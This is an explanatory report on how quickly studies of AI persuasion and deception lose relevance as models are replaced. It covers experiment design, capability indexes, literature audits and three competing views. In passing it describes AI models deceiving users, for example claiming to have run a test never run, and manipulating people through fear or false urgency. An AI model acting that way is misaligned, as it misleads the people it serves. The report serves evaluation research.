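# How quickly evaluations of AI persuasion and deception go out of date

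## How persuasion and deception are tested, and what makes a result out of date

Evaluations of AI persuasion and deception measure how much language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe or do, and how often the models mislead people. Academics, AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations, and the results appear in safety policies, legislation and the news. The studies take months, sometimes years. Developers replace their models faster than that, so a published finding about "AI" usually describes a model that already has a successor. Only some of the conclusions still hold for the newer model.

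### Persuasion, manipulation, deception

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, defines persuasion as any deliberate attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. The definition covers both a doctor with good statistics and a con artist, because it applies whether the means are honest or not. Manipulation is narrower, covering only influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. King (2026) illustrates the difference in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* with two imaginary models. One gives a person facts for a healthcare decision that leaves them better off, while the other uses fear to push them into a choice that harms them.

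Deception means leading someone to believe something false, through either a lie or a misleading selection of truths. A model that claims to have run a test it never ran deceives its user without promoting a political view or any other cause. Persuasion and deception overlap in practice, and measuring attitude change alone does not distinguish them, because an invented statistic can change a participant's attitude as much as a real one.

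Tests of persuasion and deception can measure a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone sets it up and instructs it to do its best, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use, including whether it refuses. To test capability, a researcher might instruct a model to talk people into a particular investment and count how many choose it. To test propensity, the researcher might ask for ordinary investment advice and count how often the model uses false urgency or a similar trick without being told to. King's colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. They recorded whether the models changed participants' minds, and they counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts with and without an explicit instruction to manipulate. The tactics were most frequent when the models had that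 instruction. A developer can change a model's propensity with a little more training or new standing instructions while leaving its capability roughly unchanged, so the two kinds of result may go out of date at different times.

### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment with human participants, researchers ask each person how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign people to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group talks with a model instructed to argue for the statement. The control group talks with a model about something unrelated, or has no conversation at all. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average change in the treatment group minus the average change in the control group, in percentage points.

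Suppose a thousand people rate the statement "The city should ban private cars from its centre", and the average in each group of 500 is 50. After the conversations, the treatment group averages 62 and the control group 52. The effect is the difference between the two changes, 12 minus 2, or 10 percentage points. The control group is needed because people's answers can drift when they are asked the same question twice, or because they guess what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50, so an effect of 10 points does not mean that a tenth of the participants changed sides.

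*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) follows this pattern on a large scale. UK adults discussed a political issue with a model for two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes, and the model used one of eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies. The researchers also compared a conversation with a single written message from the same model. The conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 percentage points (41 per cent) for OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52 per cent) for the later GPT-4.5. These figures imply that, with either model, a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by a little over 10.

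Studies don't all use the same units, which makes it harder to compare results across years, and a single result can be reported in several ways. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation moved participants against their initial view of universal basic income by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That is about 12 per cent of the scale's length, or 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). When the researchers converted the answers into votes for or against the proposal, the effect was 21 percentage points.

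That experiment mainly tested an assistant that covertly nudged people while they used it in the ordinary way for eight weeks. The open conversation had ten times the effect of the covert nudging. The covert treatment shifted votes by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. The standard experiment therefore seems to measure what happens when a person deliberately engages with an argument, and it may be a poor guide to less overt forms of influence, however new the model.

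Measuring attitudes also does not show whether people will act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore added behavioural measures, including donating a bonus payment and raising money through a clicking task, and found sizeable effects on these too.

### Cheaper substitutes

Experiments with thousands of paid participants are slow and expensive, and a developer a few weeks from a release may not have time for one. There are several substitutes for these experiments.

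The simplest test uses a model judge, a second model that reads a text or transcript and scores how persuasive it is or flags manipulative tactics. This costs very little, but it measures what the judge rates as persuasive. A more elaborate test uses a simulated target, a model that plays a voter or customer with a given set of opinions, and the tester checks whether those opinions shift. The target model also goes out of date, and if the tester replaces it with a newer one, this year's scores are no longer comparable with last year's.

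Researchers often test deception with games in which bluffing helps a player win, such as hidden-role games and negotiations, and count the model's wins. This gives a clear score, but the rules permit lying, so a win is evidence of capability and only weak evidence of whether the model would lie to a customer. Refusal tests instead measure propensity, by asking the model for a scam message or a batch of fake testimonials and recording how often it declines.

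Noels and colleagues included in their survey only studies that recorded a human response, and left out work that judged texts by their linguistic features alone. That seems right, because a substitute for human responses can be trusted only to the extent that someone has checked it against them, and a check made with one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### From release to citation

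After a model is released, researchers design a study, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and collect data. They then usually post a preprint, a version of the paper that goes online before other scientists have reviewed it. Journal publication follows after review and revision. The finding appears later still in policy reports and legislators' briefings, which may well refer to "AI" rather than to the specific model tested, such as GPT-4o. Newer models come into use during this process, but the result is still about the model that was tested.

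*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, and GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025. When the preprint appeared in July 2025, GPT-4o was fourteen months old and GPT-4.5 was about five. The covert-persuasion experiment shows that faster work is possible. It ran partly on Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released on 30 June 2026, and the paper came out that November even though the treatment alone lasted eight weeks.

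Health research has the same problem. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study in which people often got wrong health advice from chatbots. The participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, but by the time the study drew attention, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

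Literature reviews add a further delay and can hide it. When a study existed as both a preprint and a journal article, Noels and colleagues kept only the journal version. This is a sensible rule for quality, but it dates the evidence later than the experiment. It is better to measure a result's age from the model's release than from the paper's publication year.

### Three ways a result ages

The most obvious way a result goes out of date is that the developer replaces the model or competitors overtake it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on the research group Epoch AI's general capability scale when it came out on 24 November 2025. A year later, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, it was 61st of 240. Leads are short as well. GPT-4 held first place on that scale for roughly a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's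 o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from July 2026, put the median stay at the top since February 2024 at about seven weeks. An old measurement of GPT-4o is still true of GPT-4o, but it is now weaker evidence about the models people use.

A result can also go out of date when the model's name stays the same but the system around it changes. Noels and colleagues use the term "LLM System" for a large language model (LLM) together with its prompts, its personal data about the user and the channel through which it reaches people. Tools such as web search are also part of the system, as are reasoning settings, which control how long a model works on a problem before it answers. A change of this kind accounts for the entire three-point gap between a written message and a conversation with GPT-4o.

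Safety filters can also change a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how testers handled Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with protections that blocked some requests. Testers could count a blocked request as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this substitution on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks. Two testers could therefore publish different scores for "Claude Fable 5" without either making a mistake. A model name can also cover more than one version. Epoch's records list separate versions of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024.

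The last way a result can go out of date is through a fault in the test. A test is saturated when most models score near the maximum, so it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become saturated in one to three years. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, GPT-4o scored 84 per cent, and the best score in Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* listing is 88. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 49 per cent, compared with a best score of 97. Judging by MMLU alone, a reader would think models had improved very little since 2024.

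### A common scale, and the current models

The scale behind those rankings is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which merges many benchmarks into a single score per model. The difficulty it has to solve resembles that of comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, does this with a statistical model close to those used in educational testing, which estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

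$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates models. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. Take an invented slope of 0.1. A model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty should then score 88 per cent, and one 40 points above it 98 per cent. The first 20 points of capability add 38 percentage points to the score and the next 20 add only 10, which is saturation in miniature.

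Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. It estimates that the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. Epoch AI recalculates every model's score with each new result, so old scores change slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in one of its tables and 152 in a later one, so differences of a point or two are too small to rely on.

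As of 5 December 2026, the two models at the top of the index are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Google's newest leading model is Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed on 18 November. A week later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) singled out the same three models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The highest ECI score is 173. GPT-4o, which many still-cited persuasion experiments used, scores 128 and ranks 169th of 248.

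That difference of 45 points is a capability gap, the difference in general ability between a tested model and the best one available. Epoch infers general ability from tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. None of the benchmarks on its GPT-4o page measures whether a model can change a person's mind, so a model could gain 45 points on the index without becoming much more persuasive.

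## Three views on how far old results can be trusted

Researchers disagree about how much a gap of 45 points should lower trust in an experiment on GPT-4o. On the outdated-evidence view, the experiment understates what present models can do, so a reassuring result from it should carry little weight. On the human-limits view, people's attitudes limit how far any model can persuade them, so the result probably still roughly holds. On the test-conditions view, the date is secondary because an experiment's instructions, training and human opponents affect its result more than a newer model would.

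Some researchers' work has supported more than one of these views, so these are not rival camps. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford led experiments that support both the human-limits view and the test-conditions view. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, co-wrote a leading statement of the outdated-evidence view and, years earlier, a study that supporters of the human-limits view cite.

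### The outdated-evidence view

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes an imaginary medical study in which researchers give diagnostic questions to GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, with no web search, tools or reasoning mode. The abstract reports that large language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper turns this into a headline about AI, and a doctor who sees it concludes that AI can't diagnose patients. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but the doctor now holds a belief about all AI based on one small model tested without any aids.

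Gringras and Salahshoor call this mismatch the publication elicitation gap, the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems today's readers would assume it is about. Time is one source of the gap, but researchers can also create it by picking the cheaper of two models released together, or by leaving out a reasoning mode or search tool that ordinary users have. They audited more than 18,000 papers and found that the typical study used a model about one generation behind the best one available at the time of testing.

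The shortfalls can multiply. If each of nine features of a test, such as the reasoning mode, the tools and the wording of the prompt, reduces the model's performance by a tenth, the model reaches $0.9^9$, or 39 per cent, of its full performance. If each reduces it by a twentieth, the model reaches 63 per cent. The calculation treats the features as independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor admit is a simplification, since in practice a good prompt can make up for a missing tool.

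In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) make the case for applying this view to persuasion. They note that much of the earlier literature tested models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. An earlier study by the same three researchers and others used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. When they ran a similar comparison with newer models, the models beat campaign advertisements. They infer that gains in general ability are making models substantially more persuasive. They call for continuous benchmarking, and their own study illustrates the need for it. They launched an experiment in August 2025 with the most advanced models they could get, but developers released stronger ones so soon afterwards that they ran a second experiment in November.

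Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A published study usually tests a model weaker than the best one available, often without features that would help it.
2. The general abilities that improve between releases also make a model better at persuading and deceiving.
3. A weaker model's failure is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one would fail, although its success is good evidence that a stronger one could succeed.
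4. So an old alarming result can stand as a minimum, but an old reassuring one should carry little weight.

The asymmetry concerns capability. It doesn't extend to propensity, because a developer can train the stronger model to refuse.

Gringras and Salahshoor would not endorse the whole argument. "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," they write. They measured how far behind the frontier the tested models were but did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say which conclusions a newer model would overturn. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. Their audit therefore supports the claim that studies test weaker models, but the claim that stronger models persuade better needs separate evidence, such as the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

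### The human-limits view

Supporters of this view start from the person on the other side of the conversation:

1. How far an argument moves someone depends partly on its quality and partly on that person's existing attitudes, interests, trust and attention.
2. Once an argument is clear and relevant, further polish adds little.
3. Models reached that standard some time ago, and a new release does nothing to the listener.
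4. So persuasive effects should change slowly from one model to the next, and much of the old evidence keeps.

The evidence on polish comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They had 24 models of very different sizes write short messages on American policy issues, and measured how far each message moved its readers. The results fitted a logarithmic curve,

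$$\text{effect} = a + b \ln N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. On such a curve, growth from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much persuasive effect as growth from 10 billion to 100 billion. The second step takes ten times as many extra parameters for the same gain, and the next would take ten times as many again.

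A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so the claim of a ceiling depends on another finding. The researchers scored the messages for "task completion", meaning whether the text was coherent, stayed on the subject and argued for the assigned side. Larger models did this more reliably, and once the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect an advantage of size. The best models of early 2024 already had perfect scores. If size helped only by improving task completion, making these models larger would not make them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues therefore expected "an imminent ceiling" on what size could add.

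They attached two caveats to this. Participants read a single fixed message, without any conversation, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. Adding conversation or training models to persuade might raise the ceiling on persuasiveness. An account from Bocconi University, where one of the study's authors works, suggests that governments may need to worry less about model size and more about targeting, repetition and dialogue.

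The evidence about listeners comes from political science. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, collects decades of findings that campaigns influence people very little. Voters come to an election with party loyalties that often go back to early life, and with a sense of their own interests. Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American general elections and put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate at zero. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. People do adjust their beliefs when they learn something new, but according to the essay the adjustment is usually small and seldom lasts. It includes an exception for trusted sources, such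 as the news reports of Queen Elizabeth II's death, which almost everyone believed.

The cognitive scientist Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that chatbots have no special means of influence, unavailable to campaigners, that might let them escape these limits. Models persuade with evidence and argument, as people do, and the listener has to trust them first. If models begin to mislead people, Stafford expects that trust to fade, and the persuasive effect with it. People persuaded by a chatbot will also keep hearing from the other side. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

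Large effects in the laboratory can be consistent with this, because they fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up with participants five to ten months after the conversations and found that the effect of talking with an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If most of the effect disappears within a year, a difference of two or three points between an old model and a new one may become very small. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* discusses possible "hard psychological limits" on how far people can be moved, but suggests that attention may be the tighter constraint, since it is unclear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a machine.

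On this view, the results that last are mainly those about people. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, separates a model's age from "claim currency", the extent to which the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models and the products around them have changed. Claims about which model ranks higher or what models refuse to do may go out of date with the next release. Findings about trust, learning or working habits often last longer, although the model remains part of what the researchers tested. For persuasion, this would mean that "Claude persuades better than Grok" goes out of date sooner than "most of the effect fades within a year". Iacono offers the scheme as a proposal, and nobody has yet checked it against results from successive models.

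### The test-conditions view

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two different instructions. It shifted support for its side by about 20 percentage points when told simply to persuade, but by only 11 when told to persuade with facts and evidence. The second instruction was adapted from the one that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive.

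From results like this, one can argue:

1. A persuasive effect belongs to a whole arrangement: a model, its instructions and further training, its tools, the audience and whatever the researchers compare it with.
2. Changing the rest of the arrangement can move the result more than changing the model.
3. Studies from the same year differ widely in these respects, and many leave them out of their reports.
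4. So a reader should ask what the researchers tested before asking when they tested it.

Readers rarely see how a model was trained, but training can change how persuasive it is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed were the same size. The versions differed in their post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text. This difference affected persuasiveness more than the researchers expected a hundredfold increase in computing power to. They also had a second model choose, at each turn, the reply it rated most likely to persuade from at least 12 candidates. This allowed a small model that anyone can download to match the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants to influence voters could therefore make an old model more persuasive without waiting for a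 new one.

Supporters of the outdated-evidence view can also cite the GPT-4o comparison as a case of a newer model persuading better, because the more persuasive version came out nearly eight months after the other. Those who hold the test-conditions view can answer that a reader who knew only the model's name and size would have missed the difference. The two sides disagree partly over what counts as a new model.

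Research outside persuasion points the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, which measures what models can do on their own, where better elicitation improved results on some tasks much more than a newer version of the model did. The number of days since a model's release also doesn't capture changes in the system around it, which Iacono calls "system distance".

Whether AI persuades better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with, so two teams could test the same model in the same month and reach opposite conclusions. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over randomly recruited members of the public was almost twice its lead over elite competitive debaters. The lead disappeared when the debaters had practised with the AI and the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed.

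The result that opened the argument also weakens it. If one instruction helps Claude and harms GPT-5, a lesson about instructions may not carry over to a new model either. An old experiment can closely match the situation a reader cares about in everything except the model, but whether the rest of the setup works may depend on the model.

### Where the views part

The delay between a model's release and a study's publication matters most to the outdated-evidence view. If it were usually only a few weeks, supporters of this view would have much less to object to when a study first appeared. Supporters of the human-limits view could accept a two-year delay without much worry if the study's conclusion was about how people respond.

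The sharpest disagreement is over whether newer models persuade better when everything else stays the same. The outdated-evidence view implies that persuasive effects should rise with general capability, while the human-limits view implies that they should level off. Supporters of the test-conditions view would expect models of one generation to differ from each other about as much as from their predecessors. Researchers could distinguish these patterns by testing several generations of models with the same instructions, issues and participants.

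Whether a model's behaviour carries over from one release to the next is a separate question. The human-limits argument works because the measured effect depends on how people respond to the model's words, and people change slowly. Human responses don't limit how often a model lies or refuses a request, so someone might reasonably trust an old estimate of attitude change while distrusting an old refusal rate from the same paper.

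All of this depends on tests that can still detect a difference. Flat scores over several releases would seem to support the human-limits view, but a saturated test also produces flat scores. Persuasion experiments have a similar problem, because participants who already agree with a statement have little room to move further towards it.

The three views would lead a decision-maker to different conclusions from the same old result. An election regulator might have only a two-year-old experiment in which a chatbot barely changed voters' minds. On the outdated-evidence view, the regulator has learned little about present chatbots and should ask for a new test. On the human-limits view, the result is a fair first estimate. On the test-conditions view, the regulator should check the methods section to see whether the model was instructed or trained to persuade and whether voters could reply to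 it. If the regulator has to act before a new experiment can finish, the choice also depends on whether it would be worse to overlook a real risk or restrict a harmless product.

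## How old the tested models are when a study appears

The outdated-evidence view starts from the claim that published studies test weaker models than the best ones available. Several audits of the scientific literature support this and suggest that the gap is growing, but the cause is less clear. Part of the gap develops while a paper waits for publication, and part exists from the start because the researchers chose an old or cheap model. None of the audits covers persuasion, where the best evidence is the dates of a few well-known experiments.

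### The capability gap at the time of testing

For *Frontier Lag*, the largest of the audits, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". A language model read the titles and abstracts of the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the model's output.

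The audit calculates a capability gap for each paper, which is the difference in ECI points between the strongest model tested and the best model publicly available on the day of testing. For example, if the strongest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0 points) when the best available was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9 points), the gap would be 7.9 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months of progress behind at the time of testing. Only 17 per cent of the papers tested the best available model. The gap widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication, because researchers moved to better models about two-thirds as fast as developers released them.

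The 983 papers from 2025 and 2026 whose best tested model was GPT-3.5 or older lag far behind the rest, with a median gap of 29.35 points. Most of them named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo. That rule may overstate the gap, since the model behind ChatGPT has changed many times. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead matched the name to a model by date, the median gap for all papers fell to 9.01 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the rule.

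Besides older models, the audit separately examines the two other sources of the gap, cheaper models and undisclosed settings. In 4,014 papers, the researchers used a model although a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. That figure depends heavily on one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for 2,588 of these papers and whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, lowers the median to 8.54.

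Nobody can calculate the effect, in points, of a setting that a paper doesn't disclose. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers on models with a reasoning mode and found that only 2.2 per cent of the abstracts stated whether it was on. Among the papers whose full text they could read, the share was 21.2 per cent. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Of the abstracts, 52.5 per cent drew a conclusion about AI in general, and such conclusions became more common each year.

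The median of 10.45 points depends on an assumption about when the models were tested. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. The best available model improves over time, so an earlier assumed test date gives a smaller gap. Assuming a year between testing and publication lowers the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52.

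The low figure for dated papers has at least two possible explanations. Researchers who record the date may also try harder to get a strong model. Or most tests may happen well over 180 days before publication, in which case researchers choose better models than the main figure suggests, but readers wait longer for the results. The second explanation wouldn't help readers much, because either way the gap to the best model on the day a paper appears is closer to the 14.84 points of the no-delay calculation.

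The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in those with positive ones, a difference within the margin of error. The audit names five fields: medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A persuasion study that met its criteria would fall under "other". The median gap in the named fields ranges from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any one field.

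### Model age on the day of publication

Iacono's audit covers 40 records that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026: 25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one laboratory report. For each record, Iacono counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to when the study appeared. Readers can check a count of days more easily than points on an index.

The median model age was 281 days, and the middle half of the records fell between 75 and 478 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. Of the 40 records, 35 included a model whose developer had released a successor by the time the study appeared.

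Authors can reduce the problem by rerunning part of their experiment on a newer model before they publish. Of the 40 studies Iacono examined, three clearly did this. In a fourth, the authors added a newer model as a late check but did not present it as an update. In the other 36, readers could not tell whether the central result held on a different model.

Tested models can be old even when a journal publishes quickly. One article appeared three days after acceptance, and its newest model was already about 287 days old. The same can be true of preprints. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old, so most of that time passed before the papers were finished.

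These numbers describe the 40 records and are not estimates for AI research as a whole. Iacono chose the records by hand, with a chatbot's help in finding candidates, to cover a wide variety of tasks and ways of publishing. The whole paper took two days to produce. Iacono used no fixed search term, refined the rules along the way, and had no second person check the selection. With only 14 preprints, a few different choices could have changed the median of 56 days a good deal. The counting rule also makes the records look more up to date than they were, because it uses the newest model in each study even when most of the results come from an older one.

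### Waiting or choosing

The two audits don't show how much of the models' age comes from slow publication and how much from the choice of model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif tried to separate these causes in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). They collected 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from PubMed, the main index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For about half of the records, they could calculate the lag between a model's release and the study's publication. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of the period to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) at the end.

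Some of that rise would have happened whatever researchers did. If a developer stops updating a model and people go on studying it, its age grows by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated how fast the lag would have grown if researchers had kept to the same mix of model families as in 2023. The answer was 0.753 quarters per quarter, while the actual growth was 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer families is

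$$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 0.56$$

or 56 per cent. They would have had to avoid all of it to keep the lag constant.

They then compared types of study. The model in the typical randomised trial was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months in the typical preprint. Sixty-two per cent of trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, the difference in model age between trials and other studies almost vanished. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the models in trials are old mainly because of choices researchers could change, rather than because research is slow.

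There is good reason to doubt this, partly because the comparison rests on only 22 trials, as they acknowledge. The way they dated the models is a bigger problem. If a study named a family such as GPT-4, they counted from the family's latest release at the time of publication, whichever version the researchers had used. They did this to avoid exaggerating the lag, but it is likely to make slow research look like a poor choice of model. Suppose a team tested the first GPT-4 in 2023 and published in 2025. If OpenAI had updated the family in the meantime, most of the two-year wait would disappear from the figures. A team that started with GPT-3.5 when it was current, and also took two years, would count as having chosen a discontinued model. How much of the lag comes from slow research and how much from the choice of model therefore remains unknown.

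Researchers do keep using models for a long time, though. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 citing papers and separated papers that used a model as a research tool from those that only mentioned it. Use of a model typically rises after release, peaks and then declines. Models from 2019 reached their peak after about four years, those from 2022 after two, and those from 2023 after a year and a half.

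Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. With each later release year, the time to peak was 27 per cent shorter and the lifespan 23 per cent shorter. At that rate, a model's lifespan is 46 per cent ($0.77^3$) of that of a model released three years earlier. Some of the shortening may be a selection effect, because Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, and among recent releases those are likely to last longest. However, the result held when Trišović included only models above a minimum age.

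Even the 2023 models reached their peak about eighteen months after release, when most of them already had a successor. The study is about models as tools, but this matters for persuasion research too, because persuasion researchers use models to screen participants and check facts as well as to persuade. Researchers who have written their software and tested their instructions on one model have a practical reason to keep it, and cost is another reason. Axios describes a study of AI therapy, led by a Brown University researcher, that used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest Claude 3 model.

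### The dates of eight persuasion studies

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate GPT-4. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk to people who believed in a conspiracy theory. A preprint by Schoenegger and colleagues, now called *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who could earn a bonus. The table also includes *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues.

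Ages are in months from the release of the newest model tested. Where a study has two ages, the first is for the preprint and the second is for the journal article. The last column gives a newer model that the same developer had released by the latest publication date shown.

| Study | Newest model tested | Fieldwork and publication | Model age | Newer model already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Preprint March 2024; journal May 2025 | 12, then 26 | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
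| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Preprint April 2024; journal September 2024 | 5, then 10 | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | Preprint June 2024; journal March 2025 | 4, then 12 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Preprint May 2025, revised 2026 | 11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
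| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | GPT-4o, version of 27 March 2025 | Fieldwork December 2024 to May 2025; preprint July 2025; journal December 2025 | 4, then 8 | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024), in the US experiments | Fieldwork around elections in 2024 and 2025; journal December 2025 | 19 | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Fieldwork August and November 2025; preprint 2026 | 3 or more | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
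| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | Fieldwork October 2025 to May 2026; preprint June 2026 | Under 6 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |

In every row, the developer had released a newer model by the latest publication date. For the four studies with both a preprint and a journal article, the article appeared about five to fourteen months after the preprint. Salvi and colleagues tested GPT-4, which was a year old when they posted their preprint and more than two years old when the journal article came out. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and was three months from releasing GPT-5.

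The preprints compare better with the medical trials. Most of them came out within six months of the newest model's release, which is fast for experiments with thousands of people. But these are prominent studies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute backed some of the teams. A university group with a small budget may well be slower, or may choose an older model.

As in Iacono's audit, counting from the newest model understates the age of the other models tested. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study included GPT-5.4, but also a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released 25 months before the preprint. An averaged result across all the models in such a study combines old and new ones, so its age can't be given as a single number.

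### One study, day by day

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, has the most complete dates and was quick for its field. *Science* published it on 4 December 2025, exactly a year after the fieldwork began (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*).

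| Date | Days since fieldwork began | What happened | Age of the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2024 | 0 | Fieldwork begins | Not yet released |
| 27 February 2025 | 85 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | Not yet released |
| 27 March 2025 | 113 | OpenAI releases a new version of GPT-4o | 0 days |
| 12 May 2025 | 159 | Fieldwork ends | 46 days |
| 18 July 2025 | 226 | The team posts the preprint | 113 days |
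| 4 December 2025 | 365 | *Science* publishes the article | 252 days |

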